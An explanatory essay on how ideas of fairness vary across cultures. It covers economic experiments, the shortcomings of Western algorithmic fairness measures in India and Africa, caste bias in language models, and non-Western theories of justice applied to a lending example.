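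The difference between China and Norway has nevertheless appeared in more than one study. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) reports on an experiment in which two children did the same task but only one got a reward. Over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to redistribute it, and Norwegians were far more likely to make the split more equal. According to Tungodden, adults in China accepted almost as much luck-based inequality between five-year-olds as between adults. In this experiment, too, one person started with everything, so reluctance to interfere could also have affected the results.

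### What counts as luck

"Luck" may not mean the same thing in every country. Tungodden says that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believes that a lottery winner was meant to win is not endorsing an undeserved gain. The researchers plan to study whether religion explains part of the variation, but they cannot tell from the present data whether it reflects different views of fairness or different views of what causes events.

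People accept inequality from some kinds of luck more readily than from others. Yusof and Sartor studied "market luck", where a worker earns more because a randomly matched buyer happens to need that worker's skills. Americans accepted this inequality more readily than inequality from a plain lottery, although the workers controlled neither. Results in France and China were in the same direction. Most real income differences are more like market luck than a lottery, so experiments that use a lottery to represent luck probably make people seem less tolerant of chance inequality than they are in ordinary life.

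Small stakes seem to be a less serious problem. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes made no significant difference to measured fairness preferences. They also found that more respondents took intermediate positions than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones, and that these intermediate respondents were the majority. The division into three types therefore exaggerates how neatly people fit them. An experiment with three choices, only one of them intermediate, can't show much of the variety among intermediate positions.

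The spectators also judged anonymous strangers. Almås and colleagues designed the study this way to keep loyalty and self-interest from interfering, but many everyday disputes about fairness involve relatives, neighbours, castes or rival groups. People who would divide a bonus between strangers in the same way may still disagree about what they owe a relative.

### When the judge has something to lose

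In the ultimatum game, the decision-maker's own money is at stake. One player, the proposer, receives a sum and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; if not, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Students in rich countries usually offer between 40% and 50%, and often refuse offers below 20%.

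In 2001 Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists reported on games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player offered another a share of a sum worth about a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village of whale hunters. This range was much wider than the range among students in rich countries.

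Responders also differed between societies. The Machiguenga almost never refused a low offer, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half. The researchers linked these refusals to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates a debt and puts the receiver in a lower position.

Henrich's team ranked the societies on two features of their economies: market integration (how much people rely on buying and selling) and the payoff to cooperation (how much a family gains by working with people outside it). Lamalera's whalers need large crews and divide each catch by detailed rules, while Machiguenga families can do most of their work alone. Together the two features explained 68% of the variation in average offers between societies. Almås and colleagues point out that no society behaved purely selfishly and that the players' individual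 characteristics did not predict their behavior.

The 68% is based on about one data point per society, and the researchers ranked the societies by judgement, so the exact figure is not very reliable. In 2010 Henrich's team published results from a second round with a better measure of market integration, the share of food calories that a household buys. Offers again rose with market integration, and were also higher among members of a world religion.

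The reasons behind an offer are harder to establish. A proposer may offer half out of a sense of fairness or out of fear that the responder will refuse. Where people accept low offers, a proposer who makes one may simply expect it to be accepted, rather than hold a different moral standard. Players also interpret an unfamiliar game through something they know. When the Orma of Kenya played a related game about contributing to a common pot, they called it the "harambee game", after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Baumard and Sperber raised this problem about experiments of this kind. It affects conclusions about people's principles more than conclusions about their behaviour, since the customs that players bring to the game are part of how they treat one another.

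An experiment with children separates two motives that the ultimatum game mixes together. In 2015 Peter Blake and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Each pair sat face to face at a device with sweets on two trays. One child could pull one handle to accept the division or a second handle to reject it, in which case neither child got anything. In some trials the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four, and in others the amounts were reversed.

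In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less. Only older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also rejected divisions that gave them more. Objecting to a smaller share therefore seems to develop widely, but giving up a larger share because it is unfair to someone else depends more on where a child grows up.

The rejections do not all show a concern for fairness, since a child who refuses one sweet so that another child won't get four may just be envious. A child in Peru or Senegal who accepted the larger share might still have disliked having more but seen no sense in throwing away five sweets, since Blake's device offered no way to share them. Each country's result also comes from children in particular communities, not from a national sample.

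In the Moral Machine, an online game, players decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included China and Japan. In more unequal countries, players gave more weight to a person's social status. The players found the website themselves and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so the results can't support claims about national opinion.

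### Disagreement at home

The estimated shares from *Fairness Across the World* also show that people within a country often disagree. In both Canada, the most meritocratic country, and China, the most libertarian, two people picked at random have a more than 40% chance of holding different views. For two people picked from the whole world, the chance is about 65%. Knowing someone's country therefore helps in guessing their view, but the guess will still often be wrong.

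Some of this disagreement is related to social position and experience. In Norway, 15-year-olds from families with low income and little education were more likely to be egalitarian than other teenagers. Most Norwegian children in the fifth grade were egalitarian, but from the seventh grade onwards the meritocratic view was the most common. Almås and colleagues also describe research by Abigail Barr and co-authors, who found that people who had been unemployed were less willing to let others keep what they had earned. A national average is a poor guide to what a country's unemployed people think is fair, even though a hiring system may affect them most.

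People who share a principle can still disagree about a case. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) describes this as a main theme of recent work by Cappelen and Tungodden. Two meritocrats will disagree about taxing the rich if one thinks high incomes come from effort and the other thinks they come from inheritance. In the 60-country study, people on average believed that luck contributes more to inequality than merit does. People in richer countries were more likely than those in poorer ones to attribute inequality to background factors such as luck and family opportunities. This helps explain why many Western respondents approve of merit in the experiment but consider their own country's inequality unfair.

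Fehr and Wu (2026) observe that concerns about fairness change what happens in markets, politics and workplaces even when only some people have them. Workers who feel cheated put in less effort, and citizens protest.

### From bonuses to algorithms

Equal opportunity assumes an answer to the question that divided these spectators, because it compares only people who merit the favourable decision. In the earlier example of 90 loans, the lender could satisfy it while giving group A twice as many loans as group B. A meritocrat who regards repayment as a kind of performance can accept that, but an egalitarian may not. The experiment suggests that about a quarter of the world's people are egalitarians.

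These views match the measures only loosely, however. An egalitarian in the experiment wanted two individuals to have the same amount, while demographic parity permits any amount of inequality within each group. Even a meritocrat might support demographic parity, arguing that the ability to repay depends heavily on inherited wealth, which is luck. Libertarians fit none of the common measures well because they accept an outcome if the procedure was fair. They might ask only whether the bank applied one rule to everybody.

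The experiment also left out most of what makes algorithmic decisions difficult. Spectators judged finished work and knew for certain who had done it better, whereas a lender has to predict who will repay and will sometimes be wrong. The experiment also didn't involve groups, a history of discrimination or a machine. Moral Machine players did judge a machine's decisions, but those decisions were about who should die in a crash.

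The cost condition had a weak effect, which may be relevant to engineers' frequent objection that fairness constraints reduce accuracy. Most spectators were not much troubled by losing money for a fairer split. But a less accurate lending model also harms the borrowers who default, and spectators might take that more seriously.

Researchers have mostly surveyed the public about fairness measures in one country at a time, often the United States. In 2019 Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked American online workers how a bank should divide $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. The workers tended to prefer dividing the money in proportion to those rates, rather than equally or giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate. In the same year Megha Srivastava and colleagues showed American online workers competing algorithms' predictions for different groups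 and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Their answers best matched demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Similar participants in the same country therefore favoured a merit-based rule when judging two individuals and equal rates when judging groups.

Large international surveys usually ask about trust in AI rather than fairness. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in advanced economies did. Someone can trust a bank's algorithm without having an opinion on whether approval rates should be equal across groups. To find out whether Indians, Norwegians and Egyptians want different fairness measures, researchers would have to show them the same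 decisions, with the same groups and errors, and choose groups that matter in each country.

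## What goes wrong when standard fairness measures are used outside the West?

An audit that compares only races and sexes misses caste, a hereditary ranking that still affects Indians' education, work and income. Dalits, whom higher castes traditionally treated as untouchable, and Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples, are among those who have suffered most from it. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) regard such groups as a starting point for an audit, but argue that much else in the standard approach also fails in India.

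The team, based at Google Research, interviewed 36 people who had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists, six worked in law or public policy, and most of the others were social scientists. Twenty-four lived in India. The team also studied news reports, policy documents and earlier research on automated systems in India, such as lending apps and police face recognition.

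### Western groups, laws and philosophy

Fairness researchers mostly study race and gender, the two divisions that dominate American public debate. Some of their measurement tools are also poorly suited to other places. Researchers often check whether face recognition works on dark skin by sorting faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Several people in the study said that nobody had calibrated the scale for the range of Indian skin tones.

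Early work on algorithmic fairness dealt with policing, housing and loans in the United States, and researchers took most of their legal terms, such as "disparate impact" and "equal opportunity", from US law. The field's philosophy comes mainly from Western egalitarians and consequentialists and from John Rawls, while India's anti-caste movement drew on the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar.

A fairness measure is not wrong just because it was developed in the West. An Indian bank can calculate demographic parity between castes as easily as an American bank can calculate it between races, if it knows each applicant's caste. To show that the formulas work poorly in India, critics have to identify an assumption behind them that does not hold there. The best evidence of this in the interviews concerns records.

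### Records that do not match people

Auditors usually calculate approval rates from a database and assume that each row is one person. The interviewees described several ways this assumption fails. Indian women often borrow phones, and many people change numbers or use several SIM cards, so an app that identifies customers by phone number can combine two people in one record or split one person across two. In door-to-door surveys, the head of the household, typically a man, often answers for the women, and the surveyor records his answers as theirs.

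One interviewee had studied women who took out loans in the names of male relatives because they expected credit-scoring systems to be biased against women. The women repaid the loans, but lenders recorded the repayments under the men's names. A model trained on those records would rate the men as reliable borrowers and have no data on the women's repayments.

Other people leave no records. When Sambasivan and colleagues published their study, about half of Indians had no internet access, and most of those offline were women, rural people or Adivasis. Lending apps judged customers who had no credit history by what was on their phones. Popular apps treated calling parents daily, having more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. Many interviewees thought the designers had imagined their customers as middle-class men.

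Where data do exist, they can reflect the views of whoever supplied them. Some Indian safety apps collect reports from users and calculate a safety score for each area, which the police can use. Many of the experts worried that middle-class users were marking Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, and that the police might then patrol those areas more heavily.

### A caste gap that a gender audit misses

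Suppose that a state scholarship scheme receives 1,000 online applications, half of them from women. It has 520 scholarships to give.

| | Other applicants | Dalit applicants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: applied | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Women: approved | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| Men: applied | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Men: approved | 240 | 20 | 260 |

An auditor who compares only women with men finds that 52% of each group succeeded, which satisfies demographic parity, but misses that 20% of Dalit applicants succeeded, compared with 60% of other applicants.

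Now suppose another 200 Dalits wanted to apply but could not get online. They are not in the scheme's database, so the caste audit still gives a Dalit success rate of 20%. If we count them, only 40 of 400 Dalits got a scholarship, or 10%. Leaving people out can also hide a gap between women and men. If 150 of the 200 are women, the scheme approved 40% of women (260 of 650) and 47% of men (260 of 550), although its own records show no difference.

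The 10% figure treats the missing people as if they had applied and been refused. This is reasonable if the online form shut them out, but not if they didn't want a scholarship. The scheme's records can't show which is true, so somebody would have to find these people and ask them.

### Reservations as a fairness rule

India's constitution already provides for reservations, which are quotas that set aside scarce places in education, public jobs and legislatures for disadvantaged castes and other groups. The government first designed them for Dalits and Adivasis and later extended them to other groups. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, reservations cover between 30% and 80% of places, depending on the policy. Nearly all of their interviewees discussed reservations as a way to make algorithms fair.

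There are at least two ways to set the size of the scholarship scheme's quota for Dalits. It could match their share of the people who applied, which is 20%, or their share of the people who wanted to apply, which is a third (400 of 1,200).

| | No quota | 20% for Dalits | One third for Dalits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for Dalits | 40 | 104 | 173 |
| Scholarships for others | 480 | 416 | 347 |
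| Success rate of Dalits who applied | 20% | 52% | 87% |
| Success rate of others who applied | 60% | 52% | 43% |
| Success rate of all 400 Dalits | 10% | 26% | 43% |

The 20% quota produces demographic parity among applicants. This rests on the assumption that the people who applied are the right population to divide the scholarships between, so Dalits as a group lose places because some of them are offline. The larger quota produces parity among everyone who wanted a scholarship, on the assumption that the missing 200 have the same claim as the people who applied. But the 200 still receive nothing, because the extra 69 scholarships go to Dalits who had internet access and are probably better off. To help the 200, the state would have to accept paper forms or send someone to their villages.

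Both quotas also rest on the assumption that the scheme should not simply accept the original gap as a difference in merit. Yet the original decisions satisfy equal opportunity between castes perfectly if the scheme defines merit as passing an exam and the people who passed are exactly the 40 Dalits and 480 other applicants who won scholarships. A supporter of reservations would object that exam results partly reflect who went to a good school.

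Real admissions are more complicated because Indian universities jointly fill places in hundreds of programmes, using test scores, students' ranked preferences and several quotas. Economists have studied how to match people to places under such constraints, but Sambasivan and colleagues found that fairness researchers had given the problem little attention.

In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) argue that work on fair language technology in India should conform to the reservation system. A public university has a legal reason to follow that system, but the law does not settle whether the quotas are just or how large they should be.

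### Guessing who belongs to which caste

To compare an AI system's performance across castes, an auditor has to know or guess each person's caste. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that no one has published performance figures by caste for any AI system in use in India. Collecting people's castes for an audit would also create a file that others could misuse.

The alternative is to use proxies, but these work differently from place to place. Surnames often reveal caste or religion. Postcodes reveal less than they do in segregated American cities, because many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. A motorbike is a sign of wealth in a village but, as one interviewee put it, a nuisance in Mumbai. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised group of intersex and transgender people, may share a home, and a model designed around family households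 can wrongly flag theirs as fraudulent.

In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash could guess caste from names. The model was almost always right about whether Indian legislators from reserved seats belonged to the official category for Dalits or the one for Adivasis. When it had to choose among all four categories in the reservation system, it was right for 75.3% of people in land records from Bihar, but only 57.7% of village council heads in Rajasthan, where names often carry no caste marker.

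Wrong guesses tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose the scholarship auditor's software recognises 150 of the 200 Dalit applicants but also labels 100 of the 800 others as Dalits, and that these errors are unrelated to who won a scholarship. Of the 250 applicants labelled Dalit, 90 won scholarships (36%), compared with 430 of the other 750 (57%). The gap appears to be 21 percentage points, when it is really 40. Dasanaike found that in American data, the usual method of guessing race from surnames and addresses also underestimated racial gaps in outcomes such as voter turnout.

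The accurate guesses raise a different concern, because a system could infer caste from surnames just as the American lender's model inferred race from ZIP codes. In 2020 police in Delhi used face recognition to help arrest more than 1,000 people after protests. An official statement defended the software by saying, "It does not see faith." Sambasivan and colleagues object that a system can single out Muslims, Dalits and Adivasis through proxies even if no one trained it to identify them.

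### Caste in language models

Bhatt and colleagues tested whether programs that process English text treat Indian groups differently. They took sentences from Indian news and magazine articles, swapped one group's name for another's, and measured how the swap changed a widely used program's rating of the sentence as positive or negative. Ratings fell for "dalit" and for "obc", short for Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes.

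They also tested two language models for gender stereotypes, using 300 American names such as Mary and John and then 300 Indian names such as Rahul and Pooja. One of the models, MuRIL, had been trained on more Indian text. It appeared less biased than the other model with American names, but with Indian names they found that it had learned more stereotypes. A developer who ran only the American test would have wrongly concluded that MuRIL was safer for Indian users.

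Hiring Indian annotators was not enough to measure caste stereotypes. Bhatt and colleagues used six annotators from different regions of India, and the labels for region and religion were usable. Their attempt to collect caste stereotypes failed, possibly because the annotators knew too little about the lives of marginalised castes.

Researchers have since built several tests that include caste, among them *DECASTE* and *IndiCASA* (2025). *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond when a text states someone's identity with how they respond when it only hints at it. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something bad, without giving enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". A hint might be that one person wears a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, traditionally the highest-ranking caste.

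The bias score for these questions works out as

bias = share of answers that follow the stereotype − share that go against it

When given only hints, eight downloadable models had an average bias score of 0.60 on caste, the highest for any characteristic, compared with 0.11 on religion. A model would score 0.60 by following the stereotype in 70 of 100 answers, going against it in 10 and saying "unknown" in 20. Adding a fairness instruction and five worked examples reduced the average across all characteristics from 0.31 to 0.06, but the caste average was still 0.23. Without this help, commercial models did better than the downloadable ones, though Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15.

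When the text did contain the answer, every model's average caste score was close to zero. The models relied on caste mainly when they lacked other information, which could be a particular problem for people with few records. But the study tested the models with quiz questions rather than real decisions. Only ten people in India checked the caste hints, and the commercial models were small, cheap versions.

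Models can also leave people out. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states and compared the characters with census figures. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, castes outside the official disadvantaged categories had a share of the characters 54 percentage points above their share of the state's population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story made the mix more balanced in some states, but in others it overcorrected or left most of the gap. In stories set in Odisha, 18.2% of the caste names were invented.

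GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but there are more recent examples. Christopher, in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, reports that when the sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application in 2025, it changed his surname, which signals that he is a Dalit, to the high-caste name Sharma. In the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" from the introduction of a man who called himself a Dalit researcher. In the same report, when asked to name someone who cleans human waste by hand, Grok chose a surname linked to communities that were forced to do such work. The center is an advocacy group and used only a few types of prompt, so its examples show that this happens but not how often.

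Even a test designed for India may not work in every part of the country. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested models for stereotypes about groups in Goa, in both English and the local language, Konkani. In English, all five models preferred sentences with caste stereotypes more than half the time. In Konkani, three models built for Indian languages did so about half the time or less. Konkani speakers use local caste terms, such as "Bamon" for Brahmin, that may have been rare in the models' training data. The lower scores may therefore occur because the models are worse at Konkani, not because they are less biased.

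### Health AI in Africa, and what experts can tell us

Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, studied which groups matter for health AI in Africa. They point out that race, a standard category in American audits, is less informative in countries where most people are Black. Most Africans identify by nationality and ethnicity, and health questionnaires don't usually ask about race. Records are also missing from digital datasets because most patient files are on paper and hospitals with scanners are concentrated in cities, so a model trained on digital records will learn little about rural patients.

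The team listed characteristics that might make an AI health tool work better for some people than for others, including language, disability and colonial history. They then surveyed 57 experts and 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Depending on the characteristic, between 52% and 90% of the experts thought it very or extremely likely to affect how well AI worked for Africans. The experts ranked literacy and education, national income, language, rural or urban location, and race highest.

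The public was less worried. Depending on the characteristic, only 18% to 36% expected it to make AI work better or worse for them personally. Literacy and education, rural or urban location, and national income were again in the top five, but disability and country of residence replaced language and race. Colonial history was the characteristic people most often expected to make AI work worse for them.

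The experts and the public disagreed more clearly when asked directly about colonialism. Of the 28 experts interviewed, 57% said that colonial history affects how AI is applied in former colonies. Among the public, only 9% saw a definite link between colonialism and AI, while 36% thought there might be one and 55% saw none.

The experts may know about harms that patients can't see, or they may focus on colonialism when patients have more immediate worries. The survey can't show which is true because it measured opinions, not how well any tool worked. Its public sample also left out many of the people most at risk, because everyone in it had at least finished high school, read English very well and had some familiarity with AI.

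The disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about the Indian interviews. Sambasivan and colleagues used experts partly to stand in for the communities they work with, recruited some through personal contacts, and held all the interviews in English. People with decades of experience are a good source on how a system can fail, and a description of women borrowing in men's names is useful even if it comes from only one researcher. But 36 interviews cannot show how common a failure is or how much harm it does, and they cannot replace asking Dalit or Adivasi applicants what they would consider fair.

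### Would new groups in the same formulas be enough?

Much of this evidence is compatible with a modest response, keeping the formulas but changing the groups they compare. Comparing castes exposes the gap in the scholarship example, and testing with Indian names exposes stereotypes that tests with American names miss. Even the 20% reservation is demographic parity applied to caste. Measuring a bias also lets researchers try to reduce it. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) describes a method that lowered caste bias in several language models, though some were old and small.

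Sambasivan and colleagues nevertheless warn that making models fair for local groups can be "window dressing" if nothing else changes. Adding these groups to a fairness measure would not put the 200 missing Dalits into the scholarship database or credit women with the loans they repaid. Both problems require better ways of collecting data. The state would also still have to decide whether to base its quota on applicants or on the population, and whether an exam is a fair test of merit.

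These problems also occur in Western countries. Some Americans, for example, have no credit history. Sambasivan and colleagues accept that their concerns may apply elsewhere. The problems may be worse where half the population is offline, but nobody has measured the difference.

Adding new groups to fairness measures would do least to fix the lack of recourse. One interviewee described a blind passenger who chose electronic payment in a ride-hailing app. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Other companies accepted complaints but sometimes failed to recognise an incident until an activist contacted their staff. Automation had also removed local officials and other frontline workers who used to help people with problems. If a central server stops a family's welfare payments, the family may not know what went wrong or whom to ask.

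Outside pressure on companies and governments was also weaker in India than in the United States. US researchers could test face recognition using public datasets, journalists reported the errors, and some companies and governments suspended its use. Indian researchers often could not obtain even a system's outputs, and a journalist in the study said that the country's technology press mainly covered business. Many of the experts pointed to social audits as an alternative, in which villagers check official documents for signs of problems such as stolen public money.

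## What would non-Western ideas of justice change in a definition of fairness?

An auditor who adds caste to demographic parity still assumes that justice means equal rates between groups. Sambasivan and colleagues suspect that treating fairness as the main moral standard for AI also comes from a particular culture. They point to Aboriginal leaders in Australia, who emphasise reconciliation more than fairness in their political goals.

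To see what other ideas of justice would change, we can apply them to the lender with 90 loans. That lender could satisfy equal opportunity by lending only to the 60 people in A and 30 in B who would repay, or it could satisfy demographic parity by splitting the loans evenly, which would lead to 15 defaults in B. Confucius and Ambedkar did not write about credit scoring, so applying their ideas to this lender takes some interpretation.

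### Ambedkar on ability and privilege

B. R. Ambedkar (1891–1956), the Dalit leader who chaired the drafting of India's constitution, made his case for equality in *Annihilation of Caste*, a speech he wrote in 1936 for an event that his hosts cancelled. The text is in his *Writings and Speeches*.

Ambedkar grants that people are unequal, because what they can do depends on their physical heredity, on a social inheritance that includes parental care and education, and on their own efforts. He accepts that it may be just to reward effort. But if a society also rewards heredity and social inheritance, the winners will be those with the right birth, family name, connections and wealth. He calls this "the selection of the privileged" rather than the able. Anyone who wants to reward effort therefore has a reason to treat people as equally as possible in the other two respects.

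This argument can be written as a formula. In 1998 the economist John Roemer published a similar test, which sorts people by circumstances they did not choose, ranks them within each group, and gives the same result to people with the same rank. Suppose membership of A or B captures all the unchosen differences between applicants. The 40th strongest applicant in B has made as much effort as the 40th strongest in A, so the lender should approve the top 45 in each group, which is the even split. In practice B will include some rich families and A some poor ones, so the lender would need finer groups.

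The formula also leaves 15 people in B with debts they cannot repay. Ambedkar's concern was the conditions people start from, so better schools for B would address it more directly than these loans would.

Ambedkar's second argument was more practical. A statesman deals with too many people to judge each one's needs and abilities, so he must treat everyone alike, "not because they are alike but because classification and assortment is impossible". A bank could reply that a scoring model now does this sorting cheaply for millions of people, but Ambedkar also doubted that people fit into classes at all. The Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, wanted to replace thousands of castes with four ranks based on worth instead of birth. Ambedkar compared this to Plato's division of citizens into three types, and objected that every individual is unique. Credit scores similarly cannot show which of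 the people with the same score will default.

Ambedkar also thought that as long as Hindus used the old names for the ranks, they would keep thinking in terms of high and low birth. This is awkward for auditors, who need caste labels to find a caste gap. But he supported reservations, which depend on such labels, so he evidently thought some uses were worth the risk.

Defenders of the four ranks described the lowest rank as wards, whom the other three would teach, feed and protect. Ambedkar asked who would protect the ward from a dishonest guardian. He concluded that everyone needs an education and some means of self-defence. By the same reasoning, applicants in B would need to know why the bank refused them and have the power to challenge the decision, so that they don't have to rely on the bank's own ethics team.

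Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, apply anti-caste thought directly to AI. They object that most tests treat caste as a label attached to one person, when in daily life it works through comparisons between people. They asked one of Google's Gemini models for pictures of named people eating, praying, studying and doing other everyday things. Some of the 16 names suggested a high caste, a low caste or an ambiguous one, and others had no surname. The 1,536 pictures showed each person alone and each of the 120 possible pairs.

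In some pictures of two people praying, the person with a Brahmin name led the prayer and the person with a lower-caste name sat to one side. Other pairs that included a lower-caste name appeared at a small village or street temple instead of a large one. A test that used one name at a time could not have shown who leads whom. But the conclusions depend on how the researchers interpreted pictures from a single model, and the researchers acknowledge that names are still a kind of category.

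A lender that took this approach would look at how A and B deal with each other, as well as at approval rates. For example, it might ask whether people in B still have to borrow from moneylenders in A.

### Sen on rules and lives

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes niti, which concerns correct rules and institutions, from nyaya, which concerns what happens to people under them. Both words are Sanskrit terms for justice. Sen objects to relying on niti because having the right institutions does not prove that a society is just, as Business Today's *The truth behind justice* (2009) summarizes. In his closing chapter, which appears in The Morung Express' *Justice and the world*, Sen places John Rawls nearer to niti because Rawls's principles are about arrangements and rules, though Sen accepts that Rawls also wanted to improve people's lives.

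Srivastav (2016), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice Through Amartya Sen's Idea*, links nyaya to the enforcement of laws. That link is too narrow, since a bank can enforce a bad rule perfectly. A bank concerned with nyaya would want to know what happened to the people it accepted and refused.

Sen also doubts that there is always one perfectly just answer. In his best-known example, three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is poor and has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a serious claim. Sen thinks we can still compare the available options and rule some out. Suppose the lender kept the even split but let borrowers repay more slowly, at no extra cost, and defaults in B fell from 15 to 5. The lender should prefer this to the original even split, and can conclude this without first deciding whether the even split is fairer than lending to the 90 people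 who would repay.

Sen's other main contribution concerns what to compare between people. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) explains that a principle for sharing things out has a measure, the thing shared, and a rule for sharing it. In the lending case, demographic parity uses loans as the measure and equal approval rates across groups as the rule. Rawls's measure is resources, including rights and opportunities as well as money. In a 1979 lecture, Sen argued that this overlooks differences in what people can do with the same resources, and he proposed measuring capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be.

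Two market traders might each borrow $1,000. One uses a wheelchair and spends $300 of the loan on transport, which leaves $700 for stock, so the equal loans don't give them an equal chance of running a business. Lundgard argues that fairness measures in machine learning mostly count resources and are therefore biased against disabled people in the same way.

A lender could measure capabilities by checking, a year after making loans, how many borrowers in each group had a working business. This would take longer and intrude more on people's lives than counting approvals. Approval rates are also easier for outsiders to check, which helps when the public does not trust the lender. Someone would also have to decide which capabilities matter, and Lundgard recommends a participatory, democratic process for this.

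Ambedkar's ideas have both Indian and Western origins. He studied under the American philosopher John Dewey and repeats Dewey's description of democracy as "associated living" in *Annihilation of Caste*. In 1949 he traced Indian democracy to the rules of ancient Buddhist monastic communities. Queen (2024) argues in *Buddhist Roots of Ambedkar's Judicial Philosophy* that Western constitutions and the slogan "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity" also shaped his legal thought.

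### Ubuntu and the people around the borrower

Ubuntu is a southern African term for humaneness, usually summarized as the idea that a person is a person through other people. Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, describe a strong version in which a baby becomes a person only through contact with others. The argument is that if people owe their humanity to one another, they should care about each other's welfare and share a common life.

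In 2007, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz made this more precise by proposing that actions are right so far as they produce harmony, by which he meant that people think of themselves as "we" and act for one another's good. He defended the principle partly by showing that it explains moral judgements he considered common in Africa, such as preferring consensus to majority rule and reconciliation to retribution.

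Sabelo Mhlambi applied ubuntu to AI in 2020, arguing that the field had inherited a Western idea of the person as a reasoning individual, and that this idea had long served to exclude people. Abeba Birhane's relational ethics, published in 2021, starts with the people a system harms most. She wants developers to understand why a pattern exists before using it to make predictions.

Our lender would therefore have to find out why only 30 people in B would repay. If a factory had closed, the lender might offer to delay repayments until people found work. Ubuntu changes the lender's procedure but does not supply a rate to equalize. In 2004 South Africa's Constitutional Court referred to ubuntu when it refused to let the city of Port Elizabeth evict 68 people from private land, partly because the city had not seriously tried to reach an agreement with them. A bank could likewise have to negotiate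 before it seizes a borrower's home.

Adding relationships to the model as another feature would be the wrong response. Indian lending apps did this when they rewarded customers for calling their parents, which put orphans at a disadvantage. Ubuntu concerns what people owe one another, and a person with few connections is owed as much as anyone else.

Consensus can also be oppressive, for example if a married woman wants a loan that her husband's family opposes. According to Kwak and Stefflbauer, critics object that people have used ubuntu to justify patriarchal, heteronormative and nationalist practices. Ubuntu became prominent in the 1980s, as southern African countries moved towards Black majority rule, and its supporters often looked back to life before colonialism. Metz's list of common judgements included the view that it is wrong not to marry and have children.

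Care ethics, which American feminists such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s, also starts with relationships. Kwak and Stefflbauer think the difference is that Western theories begin with separate individuals, while African ones treat the self as inseparable from its ties to others. This difference may matter less to a loan applicant than to a theory of what a person is, because under either view, the loan officer should listen before refusing. Birhane draws on both Black feminist thought and African philosophy.

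### Confucian roles and harmony

Confucians pay more attention to the roles people hold. In the *Analects*, Confucius tells a duke that good government requires the ruler to act as a ruler, the minister as a minister, the father as a father and the son as a son. Confucians think people become good by learning to fulfil such roles, each of which involves duties to someone else. Harmony does not require everyone to be alike, just as a family does not require parents and children to do the same things.

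Yik Chan Chin of Beijing Normal University worked on a two-year study of digital ethics that included about 75 interviews with experts. She found that most countries accept the same core principles but explain them through different stories, according to Digital Watch's *WS #205 Contextualising Fairness* (2024). Chinese accounts of fairness emphasised harmony and how well people fulfil their roles, while Western accounts emphasised individual autonomy and formal equality. These findings show how experts describe fairness and may not reflect what most Chinese people think.

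Lenders and governments have roles too. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, said that people without a secure livelihood will go astray, and that a ruler who lets this happen and then punishes them has trapped them. A Confucian could make the same complaint about a state that neglects B's schools and then lets banks penalise B for defaulting. The main remedy would be for the state to do its duty, and the complaint doesn't imply any particular approval rate.

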